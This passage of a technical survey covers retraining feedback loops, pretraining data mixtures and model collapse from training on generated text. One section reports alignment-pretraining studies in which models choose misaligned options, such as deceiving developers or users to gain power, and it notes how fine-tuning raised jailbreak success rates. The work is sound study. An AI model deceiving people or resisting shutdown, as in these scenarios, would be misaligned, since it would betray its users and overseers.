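Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, takes another approach to strong feedback. He assumes that some part of each outcome doesn't depend on the model. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives more prominence to those with high predictions. If f is the deployed model's prediction for a video, the average watch time is

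αf* + βf

Here f* is the stable signal, such as the video's quality, and α is its strength. In this formula β is the strength of the feedback, not the smoothness of the loss.

The platform retrains by minimising the squared error plus a penalty, δ times the square of the prediction, which discourages large predictions. Let m be the average watch time of a video. The best new prediction a minimises (a − m)² + δa², and setting the slope to zero gives a = m/(1 + δ). Each round of retraining therefore gives

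f(t+1) = (αf* + βf(t)) / (1 + δ)

At a fixed point, f(t+1) and f(t) are the same, so (1 + δ)f = αf* + βf, and

f = αf* / (1 + δ − β)

Subtracting the fixed point from both sides of the update shows that each round multiplies the remaining error by β/(1 + δ). When feedback is positive, retraining therefore converges if δ is greater than β − 1.

Suppose the signal is 10 minutes for video A and 5 for video B, but the first model predicts 2 for A and 8 for B. Suppose also that the model's influence is nine times as strong as the signal's, with α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and no penalty. The fixed point is then f*. The error shrinks by 10% per round, so after 22 rounds it is about a tenth of its original size (0.9²² ≈ 0.098). The model ranks A above B from the eighth round on. The initial mistake fades because each round passes on only 90% of it, while the signal contributes the same amount every round.

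With β = 1.5 and no penalty, errors grow by half each round and the predictions diverge. With a penalty of δ = 1, the error shrinks by a quarter each round and falls tenfold in about eight rounds. The fixed point is 0.1f*/(2 − 1.5) = 0.2f*, or 2 minutes for A and 1 for B. The ranking is right, but the predictions are a fifth of the signal and half the actual watch times, which are 4 and 2 minutes. That may not matter to a platform that only ranks videos, but a bank that sets interest rates needs accurate numbers.

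Hardt shows how to use three successive models to estimate the feedback, β. With β = 1.5 and δ = 1, the prediction for B goes from 8 to 6.25 to about 4.94. The second change is 0.75 times the first, and multiplying that ratio by 1 + δ gives β = 1.5. Once the platform knows β, it can also calculate the stable point without the penalty, αf*/(1 − β). Here that is −0.2f*, which puts B above A and makes both watch times negative. The penalty therefore changes which answer retraining reaches, as well as speeding up convergence. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that such penalties can eliminate the meaningful stable points.

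The ranking stays the same only if feedback is about equally strong for every video. If δ stays at 1 and α at 0.1, but prominence affects A less (β = 0.5) and B more (β = 1.5), then A settles at 1/(2 − 0.5), or 0.67 minutes, and B at 0.5/(2 − 1.5), or 1 minute, so the weaker video ranks first. This follows from Hardt's formula for feedback that varies by item. On real platforms, some kinds of content probably gain more from prominence than others.

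He also assumes that every item keeps appearing in the data with its outcome, which is not true of the urn. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study lenders who see repayments only from the applicants they accept. Their example can be read as a lender choosing between two groups, where everyone would repay and 90% of applicants are in the second group. The model can favour the first group or treat both alike, and with complete data it would treat them alike. But if it starts with even a slight preference for the first group, the lender accepts only that group, sees them all repay and retrains the model, which then favours that group as strongly as it can. This happens even though the applicants' behaviour never changes. The researchers propose using worst-case estimates for rejected applicants, which keeps the model within a limited distance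 of the true stable point.

Even when all these assumptions hold, f* is only the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. If people watch alarming videos for longer wherever the platform puts them, retraining will favour alarming videos. If users' ratings of a chatbot reflect a steady liking for flattery, flattery is part of the stable signal. Hardt also extends his result to language models trained partly on their own output. The result explains why a loop may settle, but the designers must still check whether they want the resulting behaviour.

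### Feedback in a world that also drifts

Most real data changes for both reasons at once, because people respond to the model and the world moves on regardless. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − wₜ) D(θ) + wₜ Pₜ

At time t, a share wₜ of the data comes from an outside distribution Pₜ that the model doesn't affect, and the rest responds to the model as before. With ε, β and γ as in the 2020 theorem, the condition for retraining to work becomes

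ε < γ / ((1 − w) β)

where w is the smallest outside share at any time. If at least 60% of the data always comes from outside, the model's influence on the rest can be 2.5 times as strong as the original theorem allows.

However, the stable point now moves, and each new model is trained on the previous round's data. Suppose each retraining multiplies the model's distance from the current stable point by r, and the stable point then moves by d. After many rounds, the model can lag by up to d/(1 − r), which is about 1.3d when r is 0.25 and 10d when r is 0.9. Strong feedback therefore makes it harder for retraining to keep up with changes the model did not cause.

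Lee and Zrnic simulated this with credit data on 30,000 people. In the simulation, some applicants adjusted their details to get a better score, while an outside group did not. Increasing the outside group's share kept retraining closer to the stable point when that group stayed the same, but made the results worse when it changed at random every round.

Drift also undermines Hardt's method of measuring feedback. Suppose video B again has β = 1.5 and δ = 1, but a news event triples its stable signal before the second retraining. Its prediction now goes from 8 to 6.25 to about 5.44. The second change is only 0.46 times the first, so the platform would estimate β at 0.93 and wrongly conclude that it could safely drop the penalty, after which its predictions would grow without limit.

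## From 2020: how the mix of pretraining data shapes behaviour

Developers of large language models assemble most of their pretraining data themselves, which gives them more control than a lender or video platform has when it retrains on data its last model helped to produce. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was trained on roughly 82% web text, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. Google's PaLM (2022) took half of its text from forums, social media and other conversations, and 28% from the web. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) collected such figures for 17 well-known models and noted that developers rarely explained their choices.

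### How developers choose a mixture

A source's share of the mixture doesn't have to match its size. The number of times the model sees each document is

passes = share × total training tokens / tokens in the source

In a run of one trillion tokens, a model trains on each document in a 5-billion-token source four times if that source has a 2% share of the mix. At a 10% share, it does so 20 times. Too much repetition makes the model worse on new text from the same source. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), from researchers at Apple, found that developers can reuse a scarce source 15 to 20 times when they mix it with plenty of other text, far more than when they train on it alone. The best number of repetitions depends on the size of the source, the size of the model and the computing budget.

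Developers also filter their sources, usually with a small classifier that scores each document. GPT-3's quality filter favoured web pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and a set of selected web pages. A toxicity filter removes documents containing insults, threats, profanity or explicit material. Both scores are rough, and the quality score measures only how closely a document resembles text the developer considered good.

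Developers also choose the order in which a model sees its training data. Many save their best data for the end, as the K2 Team did in mid-training. In *RegMix-D*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) changed the mixture at several points during training, using small test models to plan the changes. A model with one billion weights trained this way did better across 13 tasks than one trained on a fixed mixture chosen by the existing method they extended.

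### Old data, filters and missing sources

Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each, varying the age of the data, the filters or the sources to measure the effect of each choice. They then fine-tuned the models on various tasks and compared the results.

Four of the models were pretrained on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. The researchers tested them on five tasks from news, Twitter and science, with the fine-tuning and test data sorted by year. Performance fell by an average of 0.4 points for each year between the pretraining data and the test data, compared with 2.8 points for each year between the fine-tuning data and the test data. The pretraining effect is small, but fine-tuning on data from the same year as the test data didn't remove it. The effect was fairly regular, with an average correlation of 0.61 between the time gap and the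 loss in performance. In a much smaller model, with 20 million weights, it was close to zero.

The 2022 model, the newest, did worse than older ones on test data from the Obama years, although performance fell faster when the test data was newer than the pretraining data. A benchmark from 2015 may therefore slightly understate the ability of a model trained on recent text.

Quality and toxicity filters had opposite effects. Removing the 9% of web text with the lowest quality scores raised performance on question answering by 2.5% on average, but it also made models produce more toxic text. Toxicity filtering reduced toxic output, but made models worse at recognising toxic text and at answering ordinary questions. The strictest toxicity filter, which removed 39% of the data, lowered question-answering performance by 2.7%. Some of that drop may come from having less data, but a filter that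 removed the *least* toxic 8% raised performance by 1.7%.

Books help explain the conflict, since they scored high on quality but also contained the most profanity and sexual content. A model trained without books produced less toxic text but was worse at answering questions. Books can't be the full explanation, though, because removing the highest-quality documents also increased toxic output.

Removing a source sometimes hurt performance in unexpected areas. Removing Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that supplied 27% of the data, lowered the model's performance on academic questions by 5.9%, while removing the academic sources raised it by 2.2%. The researchers suggest that general web text already covers many academic topics. Developers therefore can't assume that adding text labelled with a subject is the best way to improve a model's performance on that subject.

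### Predicting the effect of a mixture

Training a large model on every promising mixture would cost far too much. Developers instead train small models on a few mixtures and fit a formula, known as a data-mixing law, that predicts the loss for the rest. The loss is the average of −log P for each next token in text that the developer kept out of training, so lower is better. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, found that this formula works well for a fixed model size and amount of training:

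Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼ rⱼ)

Lᵢ is the loss on text from source i, and rⱼ is the share of source j in the mixture. The constant cᵢ is the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and kᵢ scales the rest. The coefficient tᵢⱼ measures how source j affects the loss on source i. If it is negative, more of source j lowers that loss.

Suppose a mixture contains only code and prose, where r is the share of code. Let the loss be 1 + 2 exp(−2r) on code and 2 + exp(−2(1 − r)) on prose. Increasing the share of code always improves the model's predictions of code and worsens its predictions of prose. If the developer cares equally about both, the best share of code is about 67%, which gives an average loss of 2.02, compared with 2.05 for an even split.

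To fit the formula, Ye and colleagues trained models of 70 million and 160 million weights on mixtures of code and web text. After they subtracted a constant from the loss, the logarithm of the result fell in a straight line as a source's share grew, which is expected from an exponential. They then fitted the formula on 24 mixtures of three sources and tested it on eight others. Its predictions for code were off by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.88 for always guessing the middle of the range. Training on one source usually had little effect on how well the models did on another, but dialogue made them better at internet text, and code and mathematics made them worse at prose.

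The researchers used the usual scaling laws, which relate loss to training time and model size, to estimate how a larger model would do on each mixture. They then fitted the mixing law to those estimates and used it to choose a mixture. A model with one billion weights trained on that mixture did as well as one trained on the default mixture would have with 48% more training steps.

In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025) included model size and training length in the law. They fitted it on language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion weights and used it to predict losses for models with 3 billion and 7 billion. The average error of their simpler law ranged from 0.31% on one collection of web text to 4.45% on Wikipedia. In a separate analysis, 10 to 20 mixtures were enough for a good fit. Even small errors can matter, because the differences in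 loss between mixtures can also be small. In the three-source experiment by Ye and colleagues, guessing the middle of the range for web text was off by only 0.10. A 1% error on a loss of 3 would be 0.03, almost a third of that.

Lower loss also doesn't guarantee better answers on every test. Shukor and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on the mixture that their law gave as best for predicting a set of high-quality instruction data. That model scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, while a model trained on the default mixture scored 25%, the same as random guessing. On several other benchmarks, the two models were within a few points of each other.

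Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, explain why real models need such a law. An ideal learner with unlimited data wouldn't need one when sources are easy to tell apart, because their shares wouldn't matter. Dai and Zheng treat each source as a list of skills, from common to rare. Sources share the common skills, such as basic grammar, but have different rare ones. A model can learn only a limited number of skills and learns those that reduce its training loss most, so rare skills from different sources compete for its capacity. If the frequency of a skill falls with the square of its position on the list, and each occurrence of an unlearned skill adds the same loss in both sources, a model trained on an 80/20 mixture gets twice as far down the first list as the second. This competition is gentler than the one Gu and colleagues saw, where small models learned almost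 nothing from a source below a critical share. More data from a source also gives the model more practice at the skills it does learn, which favours giving harder sources a larger share.

The best mixture may change with model size, because larger models have more capacity. *RegMix* (2025) assumes that it mostly doesn't, and picked a mixture using models a thousand times smaller than the final one. That mixture performed best among 64 candidates in models with one billion weights. But according to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), very small test models are unreliable when the goal includes mathematics and code, because they get too little training to learn such skills. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) takes model size into account. Its mixtures beat those from other methods in models of up to 55 billion weights, of which 1.2 billion are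 active at a time. Mixing laws extrapolate well enough to save a lot of computing power, but developers still have to check the chosen mixture on larger models.

### Text about AI and the conduct of models

A mixing law predicts how well a model will predict text, but not whether the model will deceive its users. A data source too small to affect the loss much could still make deception more or less likely. Pretraining data contains many stories, news articles and research papers about AI systems that lie or resist being shut down. A model responding as "an AI assistant" might draw on these texts to predict what such an assistant would do.

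Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how text about AI in the pretraining data affects a model's behaviour. They trained four models of 6.9 billion weights, each on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary data. Another learned from data with most text about AI filtered out, which removed about 9% of the documents. The other two learned from the ordinary data plus artificial documents, amounting to about 1% of the data, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. Other language models wrote these documents. In one set, the AI chooses a misaligned action, meaning one that goes against what its developers or users want, such as deceiving them to gain power. In the other, it considers such an action and rejects it.

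The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned. They had based the artificial documents on 2,671 of these scenarios and held back the rest. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned option at these rates:

| Pretraining data | Scenarios used for the documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
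| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The held-back scenarios matter because a model could do well on the others by reproducing memorised endings from similar stories. The effect of the good examples clearly carried over to new scenarios, but the bad examples had no effect there. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing text about AI.

All four models then went through the same post-training: supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. With a system prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, and the model given aligned examples chose it 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the model that had read about misaligned AIs now did better than the ordinary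 one. Early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. However, bad examples added only near the end of pretraining had a lasting effect.

Aligned examples also worked when they were added late in training. Without the system prompt, the post-trained model that saw aligned examples throughout its training chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time. Another model, which saw about a tenth as many and only in the last 1% of training, chose it 15.2% of the time. Developers can therefore try the method on an existing model.

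The examples modestly reduced average scores on seven benchmarks, from 49% to 45% when the examples appeared throughout training and to 47% when they came late. With examples throughout, scores on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%, while MMLU scores fell only from 53% to 51%. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per model, so some of these differences may be chance. They also tested only what models choose in short scenarios, because models of this size aren't capable enough for realistic tests of long tasks.

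### Removing dangerous knowledge

The ordinary model in that experiment came from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of filtering. The researchers removed documents related to dangerous biology, about 8% to 9% of the total with their strictest filter, and trained models of the same size on the rest. These models did no better than chance on questions about the topic when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, but they did better than chance on ordinary multiple-choice questions. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

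The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times more than the best methods for suppressing knowledge after pretraining. However, they could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering offers much less protection for a model that can search the web.

This seems at odds with the toxicity filters, which made models worse at recognising toxic text, and with the finding that good examples work better than filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because some filters target knowledge and others target tendencies. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, so a developer can remove nearly all of them. A model can be rude or deceptive without specialised knowledge, and it may need to have seen bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. This explanation fits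 the evidence so far, though the drop from 45% to 31% shows that filtering can also affect tendencies.

### How much does post-training overwrite?

Most of the models in these experiments had little or no post-training. Leading developers now use far more reinforcement learning, which could erase the tendencies a model learned from its pretraining data. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) provides the main evidence that this happens.

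The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues, another on the same number of misaligned ones, and gave a third no extra documents. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks, without safety training, which might have hidden the effect of the documents.

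On the original two-option scenarios, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. The models trained on documents about aligned AIs and those trained on documents about misaligned AIs did about equally well on most of the chat tests, which included real ChatGPT conversations that tend to provoke deception. In a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs did better. The researchers also tested the models as agents, for example on coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, and found no significant difference on average. Further RL changed the models' behaviour more than the documents had.

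OpenAI lists several reasons why the documents might have had too little effect, including that there were too few of them and that they came too late. Results from Tice and colleagues count against both explanations, since a similar number of tokens added late in training worked almost as well as ten times as many spread throughout it. The two experiments agree where they used the same test, and differ mostly on whether better choices in short scenarios carry over to chats and longer tasks.

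Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that the timing of training data matters. They inserted short comments into about 10% of their pretraining documents. In each comment, a fictional assistant reflects on the preceding text in the first person, following a written list of values. One model with 3 billion weights was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only at the end. After identical post-training, the first model chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the second. With smaller models and a fifth as much data, the gap was only about 4 points. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result shows that an experiment with small models could miss the effect.

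Late comments worked at least as well as early ones against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, so timing may matter more for a model's general priorities than for its refusals. But the benefit in the dilemmas appeared only when the example responses in SFT expressed the same values in the same style as the comments. This dependence on post-training could also help explain OpenAI's result, because post-training on mathematics and code did nothing to connect the assistant with the well-behaved AIs in the documents. Minder and colleagues didn't use RL, however, and OpenAI didn't add its documents from the start, so it is unclear whether the effect of early examples would survive the post-training of a leading model.

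When Minder and colleagues lightly fine-tuned their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, every model made worse choices in the dilemmas, although those with early comments still did better than the rest. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate of jailbreaks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early comments gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples, an older method called replay, brought the rate back to about 2% for every model. Replay therefore preserved refusals better than any change to the pretraining data did.

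## From 2023: training on text written by earlier models

Tice and colleagues deliberately put AI-written documents into their training data, but a lot of other AI-written text gets in by accident, because people publish it online and developers collect web pages to train the next model. Google researchers worried about this before ChatGPT existed. They began watermarking the output of their translation system to reduce the risk of training it on its own translations, according to Taori and Hashimoto's *Data Feedback Loops* (2022).

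If model-written text keeps accumulating, each generation of models learns partly from the one before. In 2023, a group led by Ilia Shumailov coined the term "model collapse" for the loss of variety and accuracy that can result from repeated rounds of such training. Its severity depends mostly on whether developers keep their human-written text and how much new human text they add.

### How rare items disappear

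Suppose that one in every 1,000 sentences people write mentions a certain fact, and a developer trains a model on 1,000 sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a model that reproduces the frequencies in its data never mentions the fact. If the next model trains only on sentences written by this one, it cannot learn the fact, and neither can any later model trained the same way.

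If the fact survives the first round, its frequency still changes by chance. If it turns up three times in the sample, for example, the next model mentions it three times as often as people do. The average frequency over many such experiments stays at one in 1,000, but a fact whose frequency reaches zero never comes back. The chance that the fact has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten. A fact that starts out ten times as common has about an 18% chance of disappearing within ten rounds. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

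Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare items, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. In the simple sampling process above, only one item eventually remains. Shumailov and colleagues also proved that if each round fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous round, the curve's width shrinks to zero. Suresh and colleagues found that this takes roughly as many rounds as there are samples per round. With a million samples per round, chance alone would take about a million rounds to remove all the variety, but it would remove the rarest items almost at once.

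Real models also make errors that more data doesn't fix. The training procedure may fail to find the best fit, or the model may be too simple for its data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks generates many values between the peaks, where the original data had almost none. The next model is then trained on those values as if they were real data.

### The experiment behind the warning

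Shumailov and colleagues tested OPT-125m, a small open language model from Meta with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which they divided into blocks of 64 tokens. The fine-tuned model then wrote a 64-token continuation of every block, and they trained the next model on these continuations.

The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. When later models trained for five passes on only generated text, performance fell "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This wording is ambiguous, since a rise from 20 to 28 doesn't fit a starting value of 34. When later models instead trained for ten passes, with a random 10% of the original data mixed in at each generation, performance fell only slightly.

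Later models also produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences that were still about churches. Nine generations later, the model continued the passage with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalising repetition made the results worse, doubling the perplexity compared with the original.

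The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably added to the damage. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of picking each token at random according to its probability, so it discards unlikely text in every round, even when the model has learned it perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that repeated training on generated text can harm a model, but not how much of the harm comes from finite samples.

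### Keeping the original data

In the harsher version of that experiment, each new dataset replaced the last one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that new text on the web adds to the old text rather than replacing it, and tested whether this makes a difference. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of children's stories totalling 470 million tokens. Each model then wrote a new dataset of the same size. The next model trained either on only the new stories or on all the stories so far, including the originals. The table gives the loss on held-out original stories.

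| Model | First model | Fourth model, all data kept | Fourth model, data replaced | Tenth model, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, with temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million weights | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not tested |

Temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens when it generates text. At a temperature of 1, it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. If one token has a 70% chance and the only alternative has 30%, a temperature of 0.3 raises the 70% to 94%. A low temperature removes unlikely text, as beam search does. Lowering the temperature made the loss rise far more when the researchers replaced the data, but made almost no difference when they kept all of it.

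Keeping the data also gives each model more to train on, which could explain the better results. To check this, the researchers replaced the old stories with a larger set of new ones, so that the total matched. The fourth model's loss was 2.18, better than the 2.39 without the extra stories but much worse than the 1.74 with the old data kept. The original stories therefore help beyond adding to the amount of data, even when they are only a quarter of it.

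Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the mathematics for linear regression, where each model fits a line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) to noisy data and then generates new noisy data from it. Relative to the first model, the expected error of the n-th model is

- n, if each dataset replaces the last;
- 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, if each dataset replaces the last but grows to match the total;
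- 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², if the developer keeps everything.

The last sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it is added. Its random noise moves the fitted line 1/i as far as it would if the line were fitted to that batch alone, so it adds 1/i² to the squared error. For the tenth model, the three results are 10, 2.9 and 1.55. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the limit to a wider family of statistical models.

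In this theory the error has a limit, but the first model is still the best one, because generated data adds noise but no information. The language models did improve when the researchers kept all the data, but they also trained for more steps in each round. Their original data, TinyStories, was written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rather than by people.

Results for other kinds of data varied. When the researchers kept all the data, a model that generates the shapes of molecules stayed about as accurate as before. A face-generating model's error rose slowly, and details such as glasses became rarer in its pictures. In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues concluded from their own image experiments that keeping a fixed set of real data only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued from the same curves that the error levels off.

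Using a larger sample each round can also prevent collapse, if the sample size grows fast enough. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes repeated training as a random walk. Each round moves the model's parameters by a random step, and larger samples make the steps smaller. In the regression example, doubling the generated dataset every round gives a relative error of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds 2. If the fitting method is biased, the errors add up in the same direction instead of partly cancelling, so the samples must grow even faster.

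### Adding new human text

Keeping old data limits new errors, but a developer needs new data from the real world to correct errors the first model already had. Hardt applies his analysis of retraining to this case, treating human text as the stable signal.

Let P* be the real distribution of next tokens in some context, and Pₜ the model's distribution after t rounds. Each new training set contains a share λ of text from the latest model and a share 1 − λ of new human text. With unlimited data, the best model reproduces the mixture exactly:

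Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λPₜ

Subtracting P* from both sides gives

Pₜ₊₁ − P* = λ(Pₜ − P*)

so each round multiplies the distance from the real distribution by λ, and after t rounds a fraction λᵗ of it remains. Even if 90% of the data is generated, only 35% of the original distance is left after ten rounds, because 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

A model can still reach the real distribution if the share of human text shrinks over time, but not if it shrinks too quickly. Hardt shows that the human shares of all the rounds must add up to infinity, unless some round uses human text alone. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum is infinite, and the distance from the real distribution after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of the original. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite, and the distance never falls below half of the original.

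Now suppose the developer keeps everything, and each round adds r units of human text and g units of generated text. Let Nₜ be the size of the pool on which the model Pₜ trained. The model matches the pool, so adding its own text leaves the pool's distribution unchanged, and only the human text moves it:

Nₜ₊₁Pₜ₊₁ = (Nₜ + g)Pₜ + rP*

Since Nₜ₊₁ = Nₜ + r + g, dividing by Nₜ₊₁ and subtracting P* gives

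Pₜ₊₁ − P* = (1 − r/Nₜ₊₁)(Pₜ − P*)

The pool grows by r + g each round, so r/Nₜ₊₁ is roughly r/(r + g) divided by t. Multiplying many such factors together gives a distance that shrinks in proportion to

t^(−r/(r + g))

This is much slower. If 10% of each round's additions are human, the exponent is −0.1, and the number of rounds must be multiplied by about 1,000 to halve the distance. If the pool starts at the size of one round's additions, 81% of the distance remains after ten rounds, compared with 35% for the developer who trains only on the latest mixture.

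This differs from Gerstgrasser and colleagues' finding that discarding old data causes the harm, because the two analyses concern different errors. In the regression example, the original data is sound and the errors come from finite samples, so old data helps by averaging them out. Hardt assumes unlimited data, which removes the sampling error that drives collapse. In his formula, a model trained only on its own output (λ = 1) stays the same, and a fact with a probability of one in 1,000 never disappears. He tracks an error that the first model already had, and old data preserves it.

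New human text helps with both problems. If people write 100 of the 1,000 sentences in each round of the earlier example, a fact that has disappeared has a 9.5% chance of returning each round, so it comes back after about ten rounds on average.

Under Hardt's formula, a developer does better by keeping every piece of new human text but only the latest generated text than by keeping everything or only the latest mixture. With the same amounts as before, the generated share would fall from 90% in the first round to 47% in the tenth, leaving only about 1% of the original distance. Training on human text alone would remove the whole distance at once, but the formula ignores the sampling error from a small human dataset. Both policies require the developer to tell human and generated text apart, which is hard with web text. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that AI companies share information about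 where text comes from, and warn that developers without access to older web data or large amounts of new human data may struggle to train new models.

The web contains the output of many models. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent these models as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it. A model avoids collapse if everything it learns from can be traced back, directly or through other models, to a stable source such as human data. It therefore doesn't need to train on human data itself. A model that uses human data can still collapse if it also learns from a model that trains only on its own output.

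### Is a little generated text harmful?

Most of these results concern many rounds of training. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a single round and concluded that even 1% of synthetic data can cause a form of collapse. They define this collapse as a point beyond which more training data no longer improves the model.

Their main example is again linear regression. Let p be the share of synthetic data and c² the average squared difference between the right answers in the real and synthetic data. If the model has d parameters and n training examples with noise σ², its error is approximately

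σ²d/n + p²c²

The first term is sampling error, which vanishes as the dataset size n grows, but the second doesn't depend on n. With a large dataset, the fitted line is a weighted average of the real and synthetic relationships, so it is off by p times the difference between them, and squaring this gives p²c². The model can't fit the two relationships separately because the inputs don't indicate which source they came from.

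With 1% synthetic data, the lower limit on the error is 0.0001c². If there are 100 parameters and σ² and c² are both 1, the sampling error with 10,000 examples is 0.01, a hundred times the limit. The two are equal at a million examples, and beyond that, more data can at most halve the total error. The claim is correct in this setting, but "collapse" can mean a very small loss of accuracy. If half the data is synthetic, the limit is 0.25c², which matters with far fewer examples.

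The researchers count any data that differs from the real distribution as synthetic, so outdated human text would have the same effect as model-generated text. They saw the error level off in small image networks. In tests with GPT-2 on children's stories, generated text slowed the model's improvement. They expected the improvement to stop eventually but did not observe this.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested a single round on a much larger scale. They trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. They measured the loss on a varied set of held-out English text and how much training a model needed to reach a given loss. Some of the synthetic data was web pages that another model had rephrased, either in a clearer style or as questions and answers. The rest was new text written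 in the style of a textbook.

With large amounts of training data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text. Training only on textbook-style text was clearly worse, although mixing one-third textbook-style text with web text beat web text alone after about 20 billion tokens. The best share of rephrased text was usually around 30%. Using a 70-billion-weight model to rephrase the pages gave no better results than using one with 8 billion.

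Kang and colleagues also estimated the lowest loss that each mixture could reach with unlimited data and model size. Every mixture with synthetic data had a lower estimate than web text alone. The formula above suggests the opposite, but it assumes that the real data matches the test data exactly, and they used unfiltered web pages, which may be noisier than the test text. Their estimates also extrapolate far beyond the models they trained. The results show that generated text can make pretraining more efficient at practical sizes, but they don't rule out a small limit that would appear only with much more data.

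Rephrasing also differs from the loop that Shumailov and colleagues tested, because the content still comes from human documents. Kang and colleagues never trained a second generation on the output of the first, so their results don't show whether the benefit would last over many rounds. Developers have gone beyond a one-third share of synthetic data. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes training language models only on synthetic data.

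### Choosing which generated text to keep

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. They often filter it with the kinds of checks that supply rewards in reinforcement learning, and keep only the best examples. This filtering adds information from outside the training loop, so it can prevent collapse and even improve the model.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens when the verifier, the person or system that accepts or rejects examples, is imperfect. In their theory, each round of training moves the model closer to the centre of what the verifier accepts. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the verifier accepts answers centred on 11, and each round halves the model's distance from 11. A model that starts at 8 goes to 9.5, 10.25, 10.6 and eventually 11. Its error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two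 rounds, but then rises to 1. A developer who checked only the first two rounds would conclude that the method works well. A stricter verifier only gets the model to 11 faster.

The researchers tested this on a small image generator trained on only 500 real images of handwritten digits. A second network judged how realistic the generator's pictures were, and the researchers retrained the generator on the top 10% for each digit. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without the filter, quality fell sharply. But the best judge had been trained on all 60,000 real images, so the generator benefited indirectly from data it had never trained on. With weaker judges, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

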